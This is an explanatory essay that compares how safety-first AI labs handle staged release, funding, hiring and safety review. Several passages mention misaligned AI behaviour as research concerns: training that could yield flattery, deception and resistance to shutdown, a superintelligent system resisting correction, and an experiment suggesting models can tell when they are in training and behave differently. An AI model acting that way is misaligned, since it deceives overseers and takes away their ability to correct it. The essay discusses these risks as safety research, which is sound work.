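# Do safety-first AI labs make different choices? Staged release, funding, hiring and safety review

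## What safety-first labs promise and how product pressure reaches them

A safety-first AI lab is an AI developer whose founders publicly put safety ahead of selling products. The founders of the first such labs hoped to build human-level AI, meaning machines that could match people at almost any intellectual task, and they thought the result could go very well or very badly. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that human-level AI might benefit society enormously and might do equally great damage "if built or used incorrectly". It argued that freedom from financial obligations would let it concentrate on the good outcome.

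OpenAI and Anthropic now sell AI on a large scale, and people in the field disagree about how much the labs' founding promises still matter. Some think a lab must sell products to have any influence over safety, while others think selling weakens the promises. The disagreement is partly over the facts of what the labs chose to build, when they released it, and to whom.

### Five labs and their promises

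The five labs that matter most here did not all promise the same thing. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, fits the definition of a safety-first lab most loosely. It merged with another Google team in 2023 to become Google DeepMind, which describes its origins as an interdisciplinary attempt to build general AI and uses the words "safely and responsibly" only for its present work. The founders' concern about safety is clearer in the ethics board that DeepMind set up after Google bought it in 2014, though neither company would say who sat on it.

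OpenAI's promise was mainly about money. It began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and its announcement mentioned safety by name only once, in an adverb. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that day's press release, in which the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends at "possible". The missing word proves very little, but neither version contains a detailed safety pledge.

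Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million of funding and called itself an "AI safety and research company". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the company to focus on research "in the immediate term" and deploy systems later. Deployment was therefore part of the plan from the start, so not every Anthropic product is a broken promise.

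Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much narrower commitment. It intends to offer only one product, a safe AI that surpasses human intelligence, and plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. LawZero, the nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is the only one of the five labs that set out to build a different kind of system, one that answers questions about the world without acting in it.

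| Lab | Founded | Legal form | Founding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Company; part of Google (now Alphabet) since 2014 | Build general AI through interdisciplinary research |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit at first; since 2025 a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Research into reliable and steerable AI first, deployment later |
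| SSI | 2024 | Corporation with outside investors | One product, with work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" |
| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit | Put safety "over commercial imperatives" |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This legal structure allows directors to choose safety even when doing so reduces profit. It also leaves the company wide room to decide how to measure the benefit, according to experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises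 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

### From training to release

AI models are programs whose abilities come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The computing capacity that labs use to train, test and run models is called compute. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, which comes before the lab shapes the model for particular uses. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far, so a model that qualifies this year may be a cheap alternative to newer ones next year.

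Labs also do research that is not tied to any single model. Capabilities research aims to make models more able rather than safer. The two goals overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can help with both, but the distinction matters when a lab divides its staff and compute.

A model may have to pass a safety review, which means testing followed by someone's approval, before further training, internal use or release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the process in Anthropic's filing. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies how the model could help a cyberattacker. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

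A founding promise could change whether a lab trains a particular model, what it researches, when it releases a model, and to whom. These choices can vary independently. A lab can train the most capable model in the world and give it to fifty organisations, or release on schedule to everybody while spending an unusual share of its compute on safety research. Outsiders can see more of the release decisions, because a release has a date and a list of customers, while a lab that decides against training a model may never mention it. The public record will therefore contain more about release than about training and research choices, and the absence of known cases where a promise changed those earlier choices is weak evidence that none occurred.

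### How product pressure reaches a lab

Product pressure is the push from customers, investors, rivals and staff to release sooner or to study what sells. It reaches labs most simply through revenue targets. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, describes a hypothetical launch for which customers have delivery dates and the company has reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. Nobody in the example opposes safety, but the company can put a figure and a deadline on the cost of waiting, which it usually can't do for the risk of going ahead. Sharma recommends that companies work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch: which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash, financial forecasts and pay.

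Even fast growth can fall short of expectations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, was "not good growth". He blamed, among other things, a period when the practical quality of its models was weak relative to rivals'. Revenue targets may still leave the company some choice, because it has enough money to survive a late launch. According to the same analysis, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow for the first half of the year. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to compute, about six times its cash, and it can hardly meet those commitments without very large sales.

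Investors also press labs by attaching conditions to their money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed in April 2025 to put $40 billion into OpenAI. Part of the sum depended on a corporate restructuring of the kind OpenAI was planning, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. This condition put pressure on the lab's structure, which can indirectly affect release dates because it helps determine what directors owe to shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things.

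Compute suppliers are sometimes investors too. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft, which also supplies OpenAI with computing, kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. A supplier in that position gains when the lab's models are good and when customers use them heavily. Anthropic's formal arrangement is different. It told prospective shareholders that the stock it issues mainly to strategic business partners carries no votes except where the law requires them. But a supplier can exert pressure without a vote, because a lab that has reserved chips must pay for them whether or not a model is earning anything on them.

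Rivals' launches affect labs faster than any of this. The best-known case is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, says that AI companies had until then been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Hassabis later told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and in April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs. The review is summarising one author's reporting, so its account of OpenAI's motive calls for some caution. If it is right, a lab can come under competitive pressure even when no rival is about to launch.

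Competition also affects what labs choose to research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A safety-first lab that believes this has a commercial reason to favour capabilities research long before it has to decide about a release.

Finally, product pressure can reach a lab through its own staff. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it said it needed billions of dollars for compute and for attracting and keeping talented people. The new structure let it offer employees "startup-like equity", with a cap on the return. Employees with equity gain when the company's value rises, and may lose money when a delayed release reduces sales. This gives them an incentive to favor earlier releases, but it doesn't show that they have argued for them. Many joined these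 labs because of the founding promise, and some of them may argue for delay.

A lab with no products avoids several of these routes, but it still needs funders. LawZero, which describes itself as insulated from market pressures, has a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany and support from the chipmaker Nvidia. Government grants also make a lab dependent on its funder, but a government that pays for research has much less reason than a shareholder to want a product on sale by the end of the quarter.

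### When a choice counts as changed

Every lab now talks about safety, so a lab's statements alone cannot show whether its promises made a difference. Here, a choice counts as changed if the lab gave something up to make it, the lab said at the time that safety was the reason, and rivals in the same position chose differently.

The first test is whether caution required the lab to give something up, because any software company will hold back a product that does not work. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's public purpose when she told ABC News that the "real test" comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". It also matters whether the lab gave its reason before the outcome was known, because afterward it can describe almost any delay as prudence. Finally, a comparison with rivals is needed to tell whether the lab acted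 because of its promise, or because of a new law or a danger so plain that anyone would have stopped.

Comparing labs is the weakest part of the test. No two labs are in the same position, and if rivals copy a careful lab, the difference between them disappears even though the careful lab caused the change. It then helps to ask which lab moved first and what it gave up before the others followed. The test will also miss decisions that a lab made quietly and never explained. Because it is strict, it will probably undercount real differences, but that seems better than overcounting them when companies gain from looking careful.

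To see what the test is for, suppose a lab called Larch finishes a frontier model in March. It announces that forty corporate customers will get the model immediately and everyone else will get it in June, because its safety team wants three more months of testing. A rival called Alder finishes a similar model in March and releases it to the public immediately. Larch appears to have given up three months of sales for safety.

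Suppose, however, that Larch was counting on a new data centre in March, but the grid operator cannot connect it until June. Such delays are fairly common. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst distinguishes the capacity a lab has contracted from the capacity that has power and permits, and names usage limits as one result of a shortfall. Larch's existing chips can serve only the forty customers. Its safety team finished testing in April, and its marketing department has booked a hall for a June launch and likes the exclusivity of a model that most people cannot have yet. Larch has given up no sales by limiting the release, because it had no chips to serve more customers. Alder had spare chips, so it did not face this constraint.

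Now suppose the chips were ready in March, at $100 million a month, with $300 million a month of orders waiting. Over the three-month delay, Larch would lose $900 million in sales and still owe $300 million for the chips. If its safety team was still finding serious faults in May, and Alder, with the same spare capacity, had released a model with the same faults, Larch would pass all three parts of the test, though its March announcement would have been the same as in the previous case.

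## The case for selling nothing until the goal is reached

Because Larch had customers, it had to weigh filling their orders against doing more testing. A lab without customers would never face that choice. This is the idea behind a "straight shot", which means building superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) without selling weaker models along the way. Safe Superintelligence describes itself as the first lab to attempt this. It writes that having a single goal spares it "management overhead or product cycles" and lets it work on safety and capabilities together, as technical problems.

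### Why Sutskever wants to stay out of the market

Ilya Sutskever, who runs SSI, explained the plan at length in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the market a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and said a lab outside it can concentrate on research and enter the market only when it is ready. He did not say which trade-offs he meant, but an obvious candidate is the one in Sharma's hypothetical launch, between more testing and a promised delivery date.

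Sutskever also has a technical reason for not selling anything yet. He thinks current training methods will keep improving models for a while and then "peter out", because the models are much less reliable than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. If he is right, paying customers lead researchers to polish a kind of model that cannot reach the goal, and a lab loses little by ignoring them. If he is wrong, SSI has given up revenue and experience for nothing. Rivals' models have kept improving in the year since the interview, but that doesn't settle the question, because Sutskever expected an AI that learns as well as a person to take between 5 and 20 years.

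### Does a lab without products have enough compute?

Patel asked how SSI would know which of fifty ideas could matter as much as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Rivals can test many ideas at large scale, but SSI had raised only $3 billion.

Sutskever answered that the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. Much of the money that other labs raise goes to inference, or running finished models for customers. A lab with products also needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and some of its researchers spend their time on product features. SSI has none of these expenses. He added that new ideas have often needed little hardware at first. The researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, trained it on two graphics chips. The inventors of the transformer used at most 64 chips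 in any one experiment, equivalent to about two of today's by his estimate.

Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure already excludes inference, the largest of Sutskever's deductions, yet a single year of such experiments still costs more than SSI had raised in total. If SSI had to make $3 billion last for five years, the short end of Sutskever's forecast, it could spend $600 million a year, or 10 to 12% of the estimate for OpenAI, and that would have to cover salaries too.

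Sutskever then said that what matters is how a lab uses its compute. The large labs divide theirs among many projects and several kinds of data. This would close the gap with SSI only if a lab spending $5–6 billion split it evenly among eight to ten lines of research while SSI pursued just one. That is believable for a company that works on text, images, video, speech and code. But the larger lab can move its compute to whichever line starts to look promising, while SSI has no other projects to take compute from.

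The arithmetic therefore supports only the claim that SSI can afford to find out whether an unusual idea works. Sutskever accepted that building the best possible system takes much more compute. He also agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales.

SSI seems to have reached that point in July 2026, when Nvidia (2026) announced that it was investing in the company and would supply hardware to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with what he told Patel, but it means SSI most needs outside money and chips as it nears its goal, when it would also most want to be independent.

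### Sutskever's doubts about his own plan

When Patel asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe" and gave two reasons why the plan might change. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time. He did not elaborate, but a company with no revenue would presumably struggle to finance twenty years of research. Asked how SSI would make money, he said only that the answer would "reveal itself".

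His other reason was the value of having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. He argued that watching an AI do something is much more convincing than reading an essay about what AI will do, and that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful it will become, because it will be so unlike what they use every day. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance: "You've got to be showing the thing." He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, AI companies will become much more "paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public will want to act.

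This is a large concession, because if people take safety seriously only after they have seen powerful AI, a lab that keeps its AI hidden is withholding what would make its rivals more careful. Labs with products give a similar reason for releasing their AI, which Patel summarised as letting the public get used to weaker systems first.

Patel also objected that he could not think of another engineering discipline in which people made the final product safe mostly by thinking about how to do so. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He added that some of the harm from superintelligence could come from how people use it, which a lab can hardly discover in private.

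Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question is what a lab releases first. He compared SSI's eventual product to a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

The reply brings SSI's plan closer to those of other labs, but it creates a problem for safety review. A model that keeps learning after release is no longer the same model the lab tested. SSI would need to know in advance what the model might learn and whether it would still behave safely afterwards. A gradual release gives people time to react, but SSI's would start with a system that can learn almost any job, so early mistakes could be serious.

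Patel's comparison also has a weakness. Aviation authorities can ground a fleet after a crash and investigate, but a superintelligent system might resist being shut down. Learning from failure works only while people can still correct what failed. That is a reason to do as much of the learning as possible on weaker systems, but also to want some safety guarantees before the strongest ones exist.

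### What SSI has shown so far

By 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). The forecast gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028. In the forecast, the most likely first release is a research publication or demonstration, at 30%, followed by a hosted model or an interface for developers, at 24%.

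For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, a release seemed close. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), traced the rumour to Gavin Baker, the founder of an investment firm with a stake in SSI. Baker said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, wrote that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Casado did not name the model, but people online quickly decided that it was Sutskever's.

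A day later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Baker expected the launch by early the following week. It also said the model could apparently update its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's answers) while reading a document, though nobody outside a small circle had seen the model, if it existed. No model appeared, and FutureSearch noted that more rumours in October also came to nothing.

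Outsiders have little else to judge SSI by. At the end of 2025, SSI's *Updates* (2025) consisted of a funding announcement and a letter about a change of leadership. The company has since added similar news and announcements of its compute deals. Neither this page nor SSI's homepage contains a model evaluation or a safety policy, meaning published rules that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. SSI may well have internal rules, and it needs a policy less than OpenAI does because it has no customers who could misuse its models. But a model can become dangerous during training, before anyone decides to release it, and someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company.

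Sutskever's own statements don't make SSI's progress much easier to judge. In the July 2025 leadership letter, he wrote that "we know what to do". Four months later he told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were in fact promising. He would not describe them, saying that not all ideas in machine learning can be discussed freely. Nvidia got what it called "rare access" to the research before it invested. But an investor that also sells chips looks for a technology worth scaling up, and Nvidia has not said whether it examined SSI's safety work.

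It is hard to tell whether SSI's promise has changed its choices. The company gave its reason in advance, when it made its vow about commercial pressure at its launch in June 2024, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic chose to sell. But SSI has given up sales only if it has had something to sell, and outsiders can't tell whether it is holding back a valuable model for safety's sake or has not managed to build one.

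### What insulation does not remove

Selling nothing removes some product pressure. SSI has no delivery dates or quarterly sales targets to meet, and it doesn't have to set chips aside for users. If its researchers find a worrying behaviour in a model, they can spend six months on it without breaking a contract.

SSI still has investors, though. Globes reported that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. The newspaper presented this as an estimate and named none of them, but such pressure would not be surprising, because investors who have waited years without revenue may depend on a single release for their entire return. The straight shot may therefore postpone the pressure and concentrate it on the first release, which is the most dangerous decision the company will make.

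Insulation from commercial pressure also does not slow a lab down. SSI's pledge to keep safety ahead is meant to limit its pledge to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", but the company has not published a measure of either, so outsiders cannot check which is ahead. If a rival seemed about to build superintelligence, SSI's managers would have a strong reason to hurry even with no product on sale, especially if they thought the rival would handle it badly. Having no customers could even speed up capabilities research, since people who would have worked on product features can work on new methods instead.

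SSI's secrecy also has mixed effects. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a humanlike learner, its rivals will know that it is possible and try to work out how to build one. Secrecy delays this, but it also means that if SSI has found a better way to make AI safe, the labs whose models people already use cannot adopt it.

### LawZero's attempt to build an AI without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit, also stays out of the market, while publishing much of its research. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, its founder, Yoshua Bengio, was the lead signatory of an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause, and he decided to build something himself when they carried on. He began work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024.

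LawZero's project is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most labs now build agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, but the Scientist AI is only supposed to estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero worries that today's training gives models goals that no one chose, because the models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that users approve of. One mild result is flattery, but the same training could also lead to deception and resistance to being shut down, which would be much worse.

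*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to avoid this. The system it describes first relabels its training data. If a website claims that a drug is harmless, the data will record who made the claim and when. The system must then estimate from all the evidence whether the drug is harmless. It therefore treats human opinions and desires as facts to explain, and has no reason to adopt them.

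Next, the developers train a "Predictor", Q, to estimate the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true given some context x. This estimate should match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after updating its prior beliefs on the whole dataset. A second component can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess.

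The crucial rule, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. If forecasting a bank run would cause one, the Predictor may take that into account, but training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing the run. The rule excludes forms of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that teach a model to prefer some future states of the world to others. LawZero's safety aim clearly affects what it builds, since the lab has ruled out a family of methods that could make its system more useful as an agent.

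Finally, separate code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. The increase is measured in log-odds, where a probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it. The log-odds rise from about −4.6 to −3.9, an increase of 0.7. The system would withhold the answer if the threshold were 0.5 but give it if the threshold were 1. A company with impatient customers would be tempted to set a high threshold.

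Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past the safety check and cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. In a simplified example, a Predictor misses one danger in ten, and a catastrophe requires it to miss twenty particular dangers. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all twenty is one in 10²⁰.

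The argument depends heavily on how unrelated the errors are. A gap in the data could lead the Predictor to miss all twenty dangers for the same reason, and the proof does not cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It also does not cover human misuse or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, although *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as part of LawZero's current research. The relabelling step exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished method for carrying it out, so the argument is still some distance from a working system.

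Even so, this kind of approach partly answers Patel's point about aircraft. RESI, a nonprofit institute that cryptographers helped found, argues that testing is good at finding failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. A proof can do so if its assumptions hold. LawZero has proposed experiments to check its own assumptions, and because its argument is public, other researchers can look for mistakes in it before anyone relies on the system, which they cannot do for SSI.

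LawZero also doesn't have to reach superintelligence first to matter. It wants other developers to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks harmful ones. LawZero could then affect products that millions of people use without having any products of its own. But it would depend on commercial labs, which would have to pay to run a second model and put up with it blocking some of their agents' actions. Bengio and his co-authors also want to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely, a more ambitious use that would have LawZero helping to advance the technology even though it refuses to sell it.

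LawZero has so far produced mainly papers. Besides the proposal and the safety proof, its *Research* page lists a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used the switching-off method during training and sometimes add noise when running a finished model, so a model might be able to work out that it is in training and behave differently. Any lab that tests its models for safety can use that result now. The Scientist AI is still in development. Nvidia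 donated computing resources in July 2026, on the day it announced its deal with SSI, and LawZero (2026) said it would need them to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

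## The case for selling products in order to lead on safety

LawZero ran its experiment on existing language models. Anthropic thinks much of the most useful safety research needs the newest and largest models, so a lab that cares about safety should build them itself. It also thinks a leading lab can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices. Building these models and staying in the lead both take a great deal of money, which is why Anthropic sells products.

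### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the research half of the argument, which is that safety researchers need large models. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers can hardly study them without such systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it, which helps little if neither model can find the flaws in the other's case. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

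These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a rival could provide it. Anthropic adds that research alone isn't enough, and that someone must build an organisation that can quickly put new safety methods into real systems. This seems right, though incomplete. An outside researcher can find a fault in another company's model but usually can't delay its release.

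*Core views* says the computation behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate a lab needs a thousand times as much after three years. It does not argue that a frontier lab must sell products, but its figures suggest as much. Investors have been willing to fund SSI without a product, but few would cover compute commitments the size of Anthropic's for a company with no plans to sell anything soon.

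The need for revenue is also the argument's weakest point. In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that it never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders, employees and the company itself will all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that Anthropic should explain how it will resist them if it thinks it can. He also complains that the essay doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's chief executive has since answered the second complaint more fully than the first.

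### How good practices are supposed to spread

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his answer the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors feel they must match those practices. Its published analyses of risk help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. The aim is to change how rivals behave, which a lab can do without beating them. Amodei insists that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

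The essay is most specific about hiring. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

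This might work because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them for the same reason can fix the problem without waiting for a law or an agreement among rivals. But Amodei names no practice and no company that changed, so outsiders have only his word for how strong the effect is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite one of its practices as their reason for going there because they think they should, leading the other company to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism also favours practices that researchers like. If Anthropic became known for training its models more slowly, some candidates might choose a faster lab and tell Anthropic why.

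Amodei thinks all of this works better for the leading company, which has more power to raise other companies' standards. He admits there is a "real tension" here, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. If a close second could spread good practices nearly as well, Anthropic would have much less reason to lead.

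### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

The best test of whether practices spread is Anthropic's safety policy, published in September 2023. It was the first of its kind from an AI company, and Anthropic hoped others would follow. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's appeared three months later, in December 2023, but Google DeepMind's took eight months, until May 2024, which is somewhat longer than the phrase suggests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have now followed Anthropic, and say that many modelled their frameworks on its policy.

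But governments were also asking labs for safety frameworks. Britain asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a later summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised governments to publish similar ones. Most later adopters therefore had a promise to keep, whatever they thought of Anthropic. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach makes the general point that similar frameworks at rival labs don't prove Anthropic caused them, since regulatory pressure on all the labs could have produced the same result.

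The content of the frameworks is better evidence of copying than their dates. A promise made at a summit explains why a company published something, but not why the document resembles Anthropic's. Rivals could also have learned the idea directly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which was developing and promoting the idea of such policies in 2023. The companies may also have had their own plans, and outsiders can't easily tell how far along those were.

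Still, Anthropic's example probably made rivals' policies appear sooner and look more alike. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic also says that some companies have built filters like its own against bioweapons questions. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and both Anthropic and Williams and Freund trace some of the thinking behind these laws to the voluntary policies. Companies have to follow the laws even if recruits never mention them, so this may be Anthropic's most lasting influence.

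So far, companies have mostly adopted the safety practices they can afford. Anthropic says it put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will hold for the much stronger safeguards that more capable models may need. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep up with the required safeguards, arguing, in Williams and Freund's summary, that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A race to the top was supposed to lead other companies to do so, but after two and a half years they had not matched the commitment to pause, the most demanding of Anthropic's promises.

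Anthropic's influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund fear that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. But the same revision commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, which would let another lab lead on safety for a while.

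### What Anthropic has given up

Copying is weak evidence of good intentions. Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He defended it in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company's response. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange and goes through Calvin's and Amodei's lists.

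Two of the decisions limited what customers could do with Anthropic's models. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected cyber defenders until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Masnick wrote on the technology site Techdirt that the warnings about Mythos could be superb marketing or appropriate caution, but were more likely something in between. Anthropic also filters biology questions, which annoys biologists and gives rival salespeople something to use against it. Amodei defends the filters by saying that trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons gave worrying results, and that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts. Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive" but accepts that it was expensive. Anthropic accepts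 these drawbacks even though it described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous in February.

According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth about 2% of a year's sales, based on the annual revenue rate of $9 billion that the article gives for the end of 2025. The threat was probably more serious, since it could have frightened off other customers. But Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, thinks that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge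 the government.

The company also refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control, and it supports export controls, which OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, no longer supports. The refusal loses it sales, but it is harder to see what it gives up by supporting the controls. Amodei's stated reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, also suits a company with Chinese competitors. 虎嗅网 reports in general terms that opponents accuse Anthropic of using safety to squeeze out rivals, which could be true alongside the reason Amodei gives.

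Another two entries are political. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was risky for the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges nearly the opposite, that Anthropic lobbied to kill and weaken useful regulation. The other entry is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out Anthropic's proposals for AI law. It is hard to identify a cost for this one beyond Amodei's general statement that all nine choices were very costly. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's leaked draft bill as a translation of those proposals into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).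 Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The last two items on the list are disclosure and a gift of stock. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models, which take staff time and give critics material. Amodei argues in his November essay that they help society oversee AI. Williams and Freund value the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. The gift is 5% of stock, contributed to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation that 虎嗅网 reports, far more than any other figure on the list. But shareholders bear that cost, and it makes models safer only if the fund spends the money on safety. Donors can also keep control of shares they give away. Dina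 (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reported that Amodei still votes shares that went to two charity funds, although nothing links those to the 5% fund.

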